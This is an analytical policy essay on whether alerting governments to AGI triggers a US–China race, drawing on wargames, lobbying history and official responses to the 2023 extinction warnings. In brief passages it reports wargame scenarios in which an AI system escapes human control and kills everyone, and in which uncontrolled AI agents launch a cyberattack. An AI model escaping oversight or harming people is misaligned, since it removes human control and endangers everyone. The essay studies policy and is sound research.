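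TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (2025) describes one of these games, which 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers played in Paris. Within an hour the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, told them that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. When breakthroughs had put human-level AI within reach by 2027, no team had spent anything on safety research that turn. Gruetzemacher warned the players that catastrophe was only a matter of time unless they worked together, but they distrusted one another and kept racing. One team eventually released a system without being sure it was safe, and it escaped human control and killed everyone.

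These players knew about the danger and raced anyway. They seem to have accelerated because they expected their rivals to, as in the coordination game Abraham and colleagues describe. If officials would do the same, explaining the danger might not prevent a race unless each side can check what the other is doing.

But the game's designers assumed that AGI would come soon and would probably be dangerous, and they built this into the rules. The teams were also competing from the first turn, so the game doesn't test whether anyone would have started a race without a warning. Gruetzemacher wanted players to leave with a visceral sense of how quickly things could go wrong, and a game that ended in a quiet treaty might not have given them one. Players can also take risks that officials would not, because the consequences aren't real.

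The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs exercises in which players act as governments, AI companies and AI systems. Small changes to the premise can produce a very different game. In one scenario, the American government is far more competent and more worried about AI than the scenario's designers expect it to be in reality, and it leads an international agreement to pause. In another, China is the competent and worried power, and regards both human extinction and American dominance as unacceptable. A pause in the first scenario shows what might follow if leaders already wanted one, but it isn't evidence about whether a briefing would make them want it.

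### RAND's exercises

RAND's AGI exercises are closer to a real decision by officials. In each one, 10 to 16 people spend two hours on a crisis, usually playing the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players hear intelligence reports, question an expert and discuss what to do, then receive an update and recommend a course of action. According to Girven, who works on the series, RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

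*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario that bears directly on the fear that alerting governments to AGI would start a race. Players first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. That is more than twice the Manhattan Project's peak annual spending, as scaled by Levin and Maas to the American economy of 2020. The players then heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted direct government support.

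Many players recommended investment and looser energy regulation to remove the obstacles facing American companies. They also identified ways to give the companies sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about relations with China. Some thought falling behind was a bigger danger than AI itself and wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while others worried more about safety and were prepared to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage also wanted a more aggressive response, one too fast for normal government procedures.

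The players divided as the models by Abraham and colleagues would lead one to expect, with some stressing the value of coming first and others the cost of a disaster. But nobody assigned these beliefs at random, so a hawkish player may have played down the danger because it was inconvenient for a policy he already preferred. Predd and colleagues' summary doesn't give the size of each camp, so we can't tell whether acceleration or an understanding with China was the usual choice. The players also discussed ways for the government to work with AI companies. Such cooperation could amount to a state project if officials set the goal and the pace, but it is a long way from nationalisation.

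Two Moonshots mainly tests how Americans would respond to a rival's project, because the scenario assumes that China has already decided to build AGI. The players wanted to judge whether the reported Chinese timetable was technically believable and whether the American company had really reached AGI. A government with experts who can answer such questions would be less likely to race because of a false report, and players often said the United States needed to build this ability.

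Another scenario in the series shows how much the opponent's identity matters. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four sessions that began with a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. Some players blamed China, while others suspected terrorists or an AI system acting on its own, and they proposed incompatible responses. When they learned in the second turn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, they concentrated on tracking and shutting down infected systems and on protecting power and water supplies. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe a third scenario, which 119 people played over ten sessions, about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Neither scenario began with a foreign AGI project. Officials who first hear of advanced AI as an unintended hazard may ask for different things from those who first hear of it as a Chinese programme.

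### Why offices and games produce different answers

People worried about AI risk ran or funded most of these tests. ControlAI campaigns on extinction, and Gruetzemacher wanted his players to feel the urgency. RAND paid for its exercises partly with gifts from Open Philanthropy, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and other funders of AI safety work, although it says that donors have no influence on its findings. Yet ControlAI's supporters asked for regulation, while the Paris players raced. The organisers' shared concern about AI risk therefore cannot explain much of this difference, though it may have influenced both results.

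The setting better explains the difference. An MP gives up very little by signing a statement and doesn't have to judge what China will do next. A player who holds back while the other team accelerates may lose within the hour. A president deciding whether to fund an AGI project would be closer to the player's position, so the games are better evidence of how a state would respond to a rival. The briefings are more informative about how politicians respond to the first warning, before anyone has told them that a rival is building AGI.

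Real officials have also held such exercises. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he began a planning process for AGI in 2022, before the public warnings of 2023. Officials from the defence, state, energy and commerce departments met in the White House Situation Room with representatives of the intelligence and science offices. They tried to anticipate American and Chinese decisions, and simulated the two countries' moves against each other to see how a race might develop.

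The results are classified, and Sullivan would not say how the exercises ended. While in office he came to think it quite possible that AI would go catastrophically wrong, and concluded that the government needed assertive policies to manage the risk. He still wanted the United States to win the race. Like many of the Americans polled, he saw no contradiction between winning and safety, because winning would be pointless if the AI worked against the people who built it.

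## Who told governments that AI was a race

When Sullivan began planning for AGI in 2022, technology executives, defence contractors and an official commission had been telling Washington for about five years that China might overtake the US in AI. The fullest study of how that message spread is *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu, a journalist, presented much of its argument in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer.

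Liu and three co-authors trace how technology companies used the idea of a race with China to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. They draw on congressional testimony, advertisements, policy submissions and interviews with China specialists, and follow the money and careers that connected companies to the government. They cover the years after 2017, when the idea took hold, the Biden administration's attempt to contain China, and the Trump administration's turn towards selling American technology abroad. They do not count how often executives and officials spoke of a race, so their evidence is better on what each side said than on which side said it most.

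Ó hÉigeartaigh had already called the race for global dominance largely a fiction in an essay that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. He argued that many of the people promoting it stood to gain from investment and permissive rules. Liu's article also criticises projects funded by Open Philanthropy, which she discloses is Transformer's main funder.

### The first warnings about China

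Part of the alert came from China, whose State Council published a plan in July 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions the plan alongside growing talk of an AI arms race, but notes that the plan also aimed to make society safer and more convenient. American defence firms noticed quickly. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank described a contest at least as consequential as the space race.

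In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. They were questioning him about Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had misused Facebook users' data. The next year the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the armed forces. By 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had identified technology companies and the defence establishment as the loudest proponents of an arms race.

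These people were talking about markets, surveillance and weapons. Their arguments didn't depend on AGI, and an official who believed them would have had no reason to start an AGI project.

### Altman's reported claim about a Chinese project

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that Sam Altman had told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". According to Transformer's summary, he said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. In *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, Kanchwala (2026) reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. One official concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

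If the report is accurate, it is close to a natural test of the ignition argument. The head of an AI laboratory told a government that the government's main rival had begun a crash programme to build AGI. Officials looked into the claim, found no evidence for it and did not provide the billions. A false alarm was not enough to start a race in 2017. But OpenAI had no product then that could persuade an official that AGI was near, so the same claim might be harder to dismiss now.

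The story has weaknesses as evidence. It became public nine years after the meeting, and the judgement that Altman was selling something is one official's. Altman could have believed what he said, since China had announced its national plan that year and rumours may have exaggerated it. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos in which colleagues, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, accused him of deceptions. But both men later left to found competing companies, and a general complaint about his honesty cannot establish what he believed about China in 2017. According to AI Directory, Altman answered the investigation in a blog post, but a general reply does not by itself settle the dispute about this meeting.

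Sam Altman gave a more direct warning about AGI in January 2025. In a 25-minute call, he told President-elect Trump that the technology industry would achieve AGI during Trump's administration, according to three people cited by The Japan Times (2025). Altman was preparing an announcement that would put OpenAI at the centre of the new government's AI agenda. A month earlier, he had publicly supported Trump's role in the race with China (Pringle, 2024, *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China*). By then OpenAI had famous products and very large private investors, so he no longer needed officials to take his word for what AI could do.

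### Schmidt's commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise on what AI meant for American security. Eric Schmidt chaired it, and many other members came from the technology industry. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI, and that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties with commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment.

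The report focused mainly on military AI and technological leadership. It described AI as a broad field with many uses, and competition in it as unlike the race to the moon. A race to AGI, as its advocates imagine it, would be much more like the moon race, because whoever got there first would win. A member of Congress could have accepted the whole report and concluded only that the country needed better drones, more engineers and a larger chip industry.

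This does not show what Schmidt privately expected. Four years later he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which treats superintelligence as a possible route to dominance over other states. He may have changed his mind as the technology improved, or thought in 2021 that a report about drones and budgets would be more likely to persuade Congress. Either way, the commission's report warned officials about China and AI in general.

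The spending that followed was modest for a state project. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The 2024 figure covered military uses of AI and was a little over 2 per cent of the $80 billion a year that Levin and Maas gave as the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project at its peak. The Pentagon's requests for this period do not support the claim by Computer Says Maybe, a podcast critical of the industry, that the wish to beat China gives military AI effectively unlimited funding. Individual firms did well, however. Scale AI received a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and the next year its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was outspending America threefold on AI.

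### From a research centre to the chip controls

The best place to look for any direct influence of AI safety on security policy is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose founder and funding both came from circles that feared AGI. Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, founded it at Georgetown University in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. He later served on Schmidt's commission.

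Its staff mostly studied other subjects, such as semiconductor supply chains, Chinese military purchasing and the movement of skilled workers. This work was useful to officials who had never heard of superintelligence, and it gave them little reason to learn about it. A funder worried about catastrophe might pay for such work hoping that better-informed officials would handle a later danger well. The research could also help an official who only wanted to hold China back.

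Several people from CSET then entered the Biden White House. A WIRED report cited by Transformer traces the key work on the October 2022 export controls to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. It names Matheny, along with Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who took technology posts at the White House. The controls, issued the month before ChatGPT was released, stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment needed to make them.

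The Commerce Department justified them on military and human rights grounds, saying that China could use advanced computing to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its population. Sullivan had given a broader reason that September, when he said that the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips and must keep as large a lead as possible. Such a policy would appeal to someone who expected a race to AGI, but also to someone who remembered how much American military power had owed to better electronics.

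The design of the rules is equally ambiguous. They covered chips that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips. Both developers of large AI models and weapons laboratories that simulate nuclear explosions need thousands of such chips working together. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) places the controls within a wider policy of strengthening American AI and chip-making while limiting rivals' access to the hardware.

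Liu thinks concern about AGI partly drove the policy, along with the belief that whoever built it first would gain irreversible dominance. Given their careers, this is plausible for some of the people involved. If she is right, these controls are the strongest case in which people worried about AGI influenced a major act of competition between states. But these people had joined the government as staff and advisers, so they were not outsiders alerting officials who would otherwise have remained unaware. The controls were also an attempt to slow a rival and did not include an American AGI project. Someone could support them to gain time for safety work, but Beijing had little reason to assume that motive. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American approach risks conflict and disrupts progress towards a global framework for AI safety.

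### When AGI became part of the case

ChatGPT led security officials to discuss AGI more often. Liu reports that three ideas spread in Washington's policy circles: AGI might be imminent, it might arrive suddenly, and the first country to have it would gain a decisive strategic advantage. She names Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, CSET and RAND among the groups that appear to have influenced the administration. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

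Two 2024 essays made the case to a wider audience. In one, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies build powerful AI quickly while denying its rivals the chips. The coalition would offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became democratic, and otherwise confront them with superior military power. He credited the idea to a RAND draft. In the other, Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI, and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and electricity supply. He soon started an investment fund that, according to Transformer, manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in chips, energy and data centres.

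By the end of Biden's term, officials' concern about China was strong in private as well as in public. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with his senior officials came back to China, and that the officials had weighed every move to stop it from winning in AI. This is unusually good evidence that officials believed in a race, but weaker evidence that they believed the race was to AGI.

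Trump's officials kept describing AI as a race, but many of them stopped treating AGI as the goal. His adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and David Sacks, who oversaw AI policy at the White House, defined victory as the world running on American technology. Trump still wrote in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues record. Officials can evidently keep the slogan while disagreeing about what the race is for, or whether it has an end. A congressional commission recommended a national AGI project in 2024, but the general enthusiasm for beating China did not depend on that goal.

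### What the messengers asked for

Companies invoked the race with China most consistently to oppose regulation. In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website run by opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models. The website warned that the bill would let China take the lead. In 2025, the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements making a similar case. OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration that year mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of requests that included relief from copyright restrictions on training data.

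The same argument appeared in Congress. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and identifies "AI nationalism" as a theme. One executive used China as an example of too much government control, telling senators to avoid its state-driven model of regulation. At a hearing in May 2025, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, and Altman asked for sensible regulation that would not slow companies down.

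The main messages differed in what they feared and what they sought.

| Messenger | Year | Warning | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, as reported | 2017 | China has an AGI project | Billions of dollars for OpenAI |
| Zuckerberg | 2018 | Chinese firms face looser rules | Fewer limits on new technology |
| Schmidt's commission | 2021 | China may lead in military and commercial AI | Defence and research money, chip controls |
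| Amodei | 2024 | An authoritarian state may build powerful AI first | An allied lead, tighter chip controls |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | China will wake up to AGI | A vast expansion of computing and energy |
| Opponents of SB 1047 | 2024 | China will take the lead | No mandatory safety tests |

Only the 2017 request reportedly sought direct state funding for a laboratory to keep up with a foreign AGI project. Most of the others were lobbying within a race between companies, and asked the government to buy more, build infrastructure, restrain China or leave American firms alone. The Internet Governance Project (2026) points out that the race narrative, by tying digital technology to national security, encourages the government to review and license American AI as well as to exclude foreigners. Firms that invoke China to avoid supervision may therefore be giving officials a reason to take charge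 later.

### How the fear of AGI reached the companies

The three people in the table who warned about AGI or something close to it had all worked at OpenAI, whose founders wanted to make AGI safe. The list is small and selective, but it suggests that early warnings could have reached governments indirectly, by inspiring entrepreneurs to build companies that then told officials how powerful AI would be.

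In his January 2025 essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Ben Landau-Taylor made a related charge, that the movement to prevent dangerous AI had helped to bring it about, in part by inspiring people who went on to found the leading AI companies. Altman had similarly credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2023 with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but he was in a position to know about OpenAI. The movement also helped fund OpenAI, through $30 million from Open Philanthropy.

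Defenders of the movement can reply that AI would have advanced anyway. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and Google, Facebook and several Chinese firms had commercial reasons to develop AI. On this view, the companies that the movement inspired changed who led the field and perhaps brought progress forward by a few years. Defenders can also point out that Yudkowsky warned people against rushing to build AGI, so a founder who rushed was ignoring his advice. That is a fair defense against blame, but it matters less to whether his warnings helped cause a race, because a warning can have an effect that its author opposed.

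A harder question for Landau-Taylor's argument is what else worried people should have done. If they had said nothing, the companies might have had fewer staff who cared about safety, and governments fewer advisers who understood the danger. Yet those advisers may also have strengthened the companies. The AI Now Institute argues that official interest in extinction risk brought governments closer to the technology industry, because most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and industry-led. It cites Scale AI's part in testing for the American AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to evaluate advanced models.

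The indirect route explains only some of the lobbying. Zuckerberg, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz could see the commercial value of mentioning China without fearing extinction. But where the route did operate, it exposed a flaw in keeping quiet around governments. People who avoided officials still talked freely to entrepreneurs, who had their own reasons to approach officials and would present AI as an opportunity. In the terms of Abraham and colleagues' model, an official who heard about AGI from a company seeking money would learn more about the value of winning than about how much harm a disaster would do.

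### Whether lobbyists led or followed

American officials had reasons to compete with China that did not come from AI companies. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from supplying chips for Chinese supercomputers that the administration linked to nuclear weapons work. The Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, in April 2017, three months before China published its AI plan. The American narrative presents leadership in AI as a way to preserve global leadership and military superiority, according to an article presented by the British International Studies Association, and both aims are far older than the current AI industry.

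Lobbyists may have adopted a concern about China that the government already had. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu it was an open secret in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. That could only be true if officials already cared about China. According to Responsible Statecraft, Marc Andreessen says that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their position when he raises China. His account is evidence that the argument changes minds on regulation, though he has an interest in appearing persuasive. It also suggests that his listeners already accepted the rivalry he was appealing to.

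A government that merely repeated what the industry told it would not have imposed the chip controls, which hurt some of the most powerful American companies. Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, called such controls misguided and wanted to keep selling. Under Trump, policy moved closer to Nvidia's position, a change that Phenomenal World (2025) attributes partly to American technology executives who had reached the limits of what hardware controls could earn them and were looking abroad. But Anthropic supported tight controls throughout. With companies on both sides, almost any policy would have matched what some company had asked for, so a match is weak evidence that the company's request caused the policy.

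Shared details and shared staff are better evidence of influence. Schmidt's commission called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment in 2021, and the administration imposed such controls in 2022 with help from people in the same circle, so it is likely that the commission influenced the policy. But Matheny and his colleagues may have held the same views in both jobs, in which case the report recorded those views without persuading anyone in the White House. Internal papers from the months before October 2022 would help show which happened, particularly if they showed which officials mentioned AGI and whether anyone changed position after hearing about it.

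Altman's reported 2017 meeting is valuable because an official at least recalled how he or she judged the claim, and intelligence agencies reportedly checked it. In most of the other cases, the documents contain the message and a later policy, but readers have to guess how the listener reacted.

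## How governments responded to the 2023 extinction warnings

Between March and May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of several AI companies publicly warned that advanced AI might threaten human survival. These warnings come closer than private lobbying to a before-and-after test of whether alerting governments to AGI starts a race between states. They had known dates and were addressed partly to governments, and reporters then asked officials for their views. If such warnings do start a race, the following months should contain new state efforts to build AGI, or at least officials calling for them.

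### What the warnings said

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It also called for new regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI output, liability for harm and public money for safety research. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

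On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, announced that he had left Google. In a post quoted in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google to speak about* (2023), he wrote that he wanted to discuss AI's dangers without having to consider the effect on the company. Hinton thought that AI might eventually get rid of humanity. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he told the New York Times that scientists should make sure they can control AI before they expand it further.

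The third warning, published on 30 May, was a single sentence. Its signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) records. They included Hinton, Bengio, professors at Chinese universities and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. More than 350 researchers and executives had signed, according to The Daily Beast's *AI Industry Leaders Issue Stark Warning on ‘Risk of Extinction’*.

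Neither the letter nor the statement mentions China or military advantage, and the letter describes a race between companies. In the terms of Abraham and colleagues' model, officials who read only these texts would learn more about how harmful a disaster would be than about the value of coming first. But the comparison with nuclear war could suggest both. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks urged people to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb was built. He meant conversations about international cooperation, but those that Szilard and Einstein started led to the Manhattan Project.

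### What officials said about them

At a White House briefing at the end of March, a Fox News reporter quoted a researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expected everyone on Earth to die unless AI development paused indefinitely. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, and others in the room chuckled, according to The Independent's *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*. She replied that the White House already had a comprehensive blueprint from the previous October. This was a non-binding set of principles, mostly about matters such as discrimination and privacy. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* reports that the National Security Council did not comment on the proposed moratorium within 24 hours.

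The White House's tone had changed two months later, on 31 May, when a reporter asked the National Security Council's spokesman, John Kirby, whether the administration took the new extinction statement seriously. He answered that "we're taking this extremely seriously", and that the administration had done so since coming into office, according to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and National Security Council Coordinator* (2023). A spokesman is unlikely to admit that the government ignored a threat to humanity, so his answer is weak evidence that anyone had changed their mind. But it fits with Sullivan's planning for AGI in 2022. If Kirby was right, the president's closest advisers had already considered most of what was in the statement.

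The next day Biden told graduating cadets at the US Air Force Academy that he had met eight leading AI scientists. *Biden says artificial intelligence scientists worried about tech overtaking human thinking* (Musto, 2023) quotes him as saying that some were "very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning". He reportedly concluded only that "we've got a lot to deal with". When Chalmers discussed a similar idea with West Point cadets thirteen years earlier, they thought first of a foreign rival.

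The best account of what moved Biden comes from Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told them that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and heard software that could imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. He worried about older people losing money to callers who sounded like their relatives. He and Reed also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and Reed thought it added to Biden's worries. Tomasik had argued in 2013 that films already spread the idea of super-powerful AI, and this one seems to have spread it to a president. Boak and O'Brien do not mention the open letter or the extinction statement among the things that influenced him.

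Leaders in Europe gave the warnings more credit. On the day of the extinction statement, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said that people would be concerned by it and that the government was "looking very carefully at this" (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). That October, he quoted the statement in a speech and said that when so many of the biggest developers warned of such risks, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He added that people need not lose sleep over the danger and that some experts thought it would never arise.

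In June, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that the world must take the experts' warnings seriously. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called it telling that "even the makers and inventors of AI" wanted political leaders to regulate (von der Leyen, 2023, *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*). Three days later, she cited the extinction statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament and proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change (ANSA, 2023).

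Bostrom predicted in 2014 that governments would respond once prestigious scientists thought superintelligence might be near. The signatories of the 2023 warnings had that prestige, but they made no joint claim about how near superintelligence was.

### The British taskforce before and after

Britain is the clearest case for comparison because its government started a national AI programme just before the warnings. In mid-March 2023, ministers used a defence and foreign policy review to announce a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The open letter appeared the following week.

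Ministers first presented the taskforce mainly as a way to compete. In a press release of 24 April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the UK Government said the taskforce would build "sovereign" national capabilities and make the country "globally competitive in this strategic technology". The government planned to spend the money on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying them for public services. It also promised safe and reliable models, but presented safety chiefly as a way to win the trust of customers and voters.

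On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The extinction statement followed six days later. In early June Matt Clifford, Sunak's adviser on the taskforce, said that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans", and argued for regulating AI producers worldwide, according to The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons within two* (2023).

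By 18 June the UK Government had announced, in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, that the investor Ian Hogarth would chair the taskforce and that safety research would be a new key focus for the coming months. The budget was still £100 million. In October Sunak said this was more funding for AI safety than any other country had provided, and announced that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

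The British government had already set aside money to build up its own AI, and it moved that money towards safety after hearing that AI might kill everyone. This is the opposite of the sequence the ignition argument predicts. The warnings probably contributed, since Sunak gave them as a reason for acting, but he had met privately with the three companies before the extinction statement came out. The people he met, who later signed the statement, may have persuaded him in person.

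The change was also incomplete. Sunak kept a separate plan from the March budget to spend about £900 million on computing, nine times as much as on the taskforce. In October he argued that leading in safe AI would also bring Britain jobs and investment. British ministers had as little to lose from restraint as the MPs who signed ControlAI's statement.

### Classifying what governments did

The table covers the main official acts from the open letter to the end of November 2024, 18 months after the extinction statement. An act counts as restraint if it sets limits, tests or reporting duties for AI, or creates a body to study its dangers. It counts as competition if it builds up a country's own AI or military use of AI, or holds back a rival's. An act that does both to a substantial degree counts as both. The classifications are based on what governments ordered, funded or formally called for,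 not on leaders' speeches.

| Date | Act | Class | Begun before the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | US Senate hearing on rules for AI | Restraint | No |
| June 2023 | Britain's £100 million taskforce takes up safety research | Both | Yes |
| July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House | Restraint | No |
| July 2023 | First UN Security Council debate on AI | Restraint | No |
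| July 2023 | Chinese rules for generative AI services | Restraint | Partly |
| August 2023 | Replicator, a Pentagon drone programme | Competition | Partly |
| September 2023 | EU opens its supercomputers to AI start-ups | Competition | No |
| October 2023 | Tighter American chip controls | Competition | Yes |
| October 2023 | China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Both | No |
| October 2023 | US Executive Order 14110 | Both | No |
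| November 2023 | Bletchley summit and declaration | Restraint | No |
| November 2023 | British and American AI safety institutes | Restraint | Partly |
| March 2024 | UN General Assembly resolution on safe AI | Restraint | No |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Restraint | Yes |
| October 2024 | US national security memorandum on AI | Both | No |

Eight of the fifteen acts are restraints, three are competitive and four are both. Nine of the fifteen began after the letter. Of those nine, five are restraints and only one, the European offer of computing time, is purely competitive. None of the fifteen set up a national AGI project.

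These totals are rough, because they give a Senate hearing the same weight as a European law and omit any secret programmes. Another author might also choose different acts or count Executive Order 14110 as restraint. Even "restraint" is a generous word for much of the list, since no government made a company stop training a model. Aguirre (2024) wrote *The Pause Letter* on behalf of the institute that had published the letter a year earlier. He welcomed a "flurry of regulatory activity", but thought that the companies had, if anything, sped up and that the most powerful systems were still largely ungoverned.

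### The main acts

The United States first responded with a Senate hearing and promises from companies. At the hearing, on 16 May, Altman proposed a government agency to license the most powerful models. In July seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test models before release, partly with outside experts, and protect them from theft. The White House had no power to enforce these promises.

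Biden went further on 30 October, when he signed Executive Order 14110. According to Boak and O'Brien, he had told his chief of staff that the government must move at least as fast as the technology. He used the Defense Production Act to make leading developers share safety test results with the government. This requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. He also ordered testing standards and guidance on labelling AI-generated content.

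In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president direct industry for national defence, to obtain information from AI companies. A president who wanted to take charge of AGI development would probably use the same law. The order also told agencies to attract foreign AI specialists and give researchers access to computing power, which would strengthen American AI.

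Parts of Biden's order match the open letter, such as the tracking of powerful models and large computing clusters. The match on watermarks is weaker evidence of the letter's influence, since Boak and O'Brien trace Biden's interest in labelling to the fake images and voices he had encountered. Labour and civil rights groups had also pressed him to deal with harms that AI was already causing. The order left out the letter's two boldest requests, a pause and a new regulator.

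Two days later, the British government opened the summit at Bletchley Park. The 28 signatories to its declaration, including the United States and China, agreed that AI should be safe and "human-centric", according to the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They also recognised that the most advanced AI had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", as ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reports. The declaration was not binding, but Sunak had invited China despite objections, on the grounds that a serious strategy must at least try to engage every leading AI power. The ignition argument predicts a different response to a rival.

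Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after the United States tightened its chip controls. The Chinese government called for risk-based testing, human control of AI and an international institution under the UN. It also asserted every country's equal right to develop AI and opposed technological barriers and exclusive groups, an obvious reference to American policy. The government did not propose a race to AGI, but lifting those barriers would help China build more powerful AI, so this report counts the initiative as both a safety measure and a capability measure.

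The UN Security Council held its first debate on AI in July 2023, with Britain in the chair. Yi Zeng, who had signed the open letter, briefed the members alongside Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. These steps required almost nothing of the great powers, so they are better evidence of how governments wanted to appear than of what they planned to do.

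The European Union's response combined restraint with competition. In one speech, von der Leyen cited the extinction statement and also promised AI start-ups faster access to Europe's supercomputers to train their models, according to Science|Business (2023). The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, well before the warnings. In late 2023, negotiators added duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for those that posed "systemic risk". The warnings may have helped shape that addition, but ChatGPT's release had already exposed a gap in the original draft.

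### Defence programmes in the same months

The American armed forces kept pursuing military AI while civilian officials discussed safety. In August 2023 the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, launched Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. She presented it as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Pentagon also set up a task force that month to examine military uses of generative AI.

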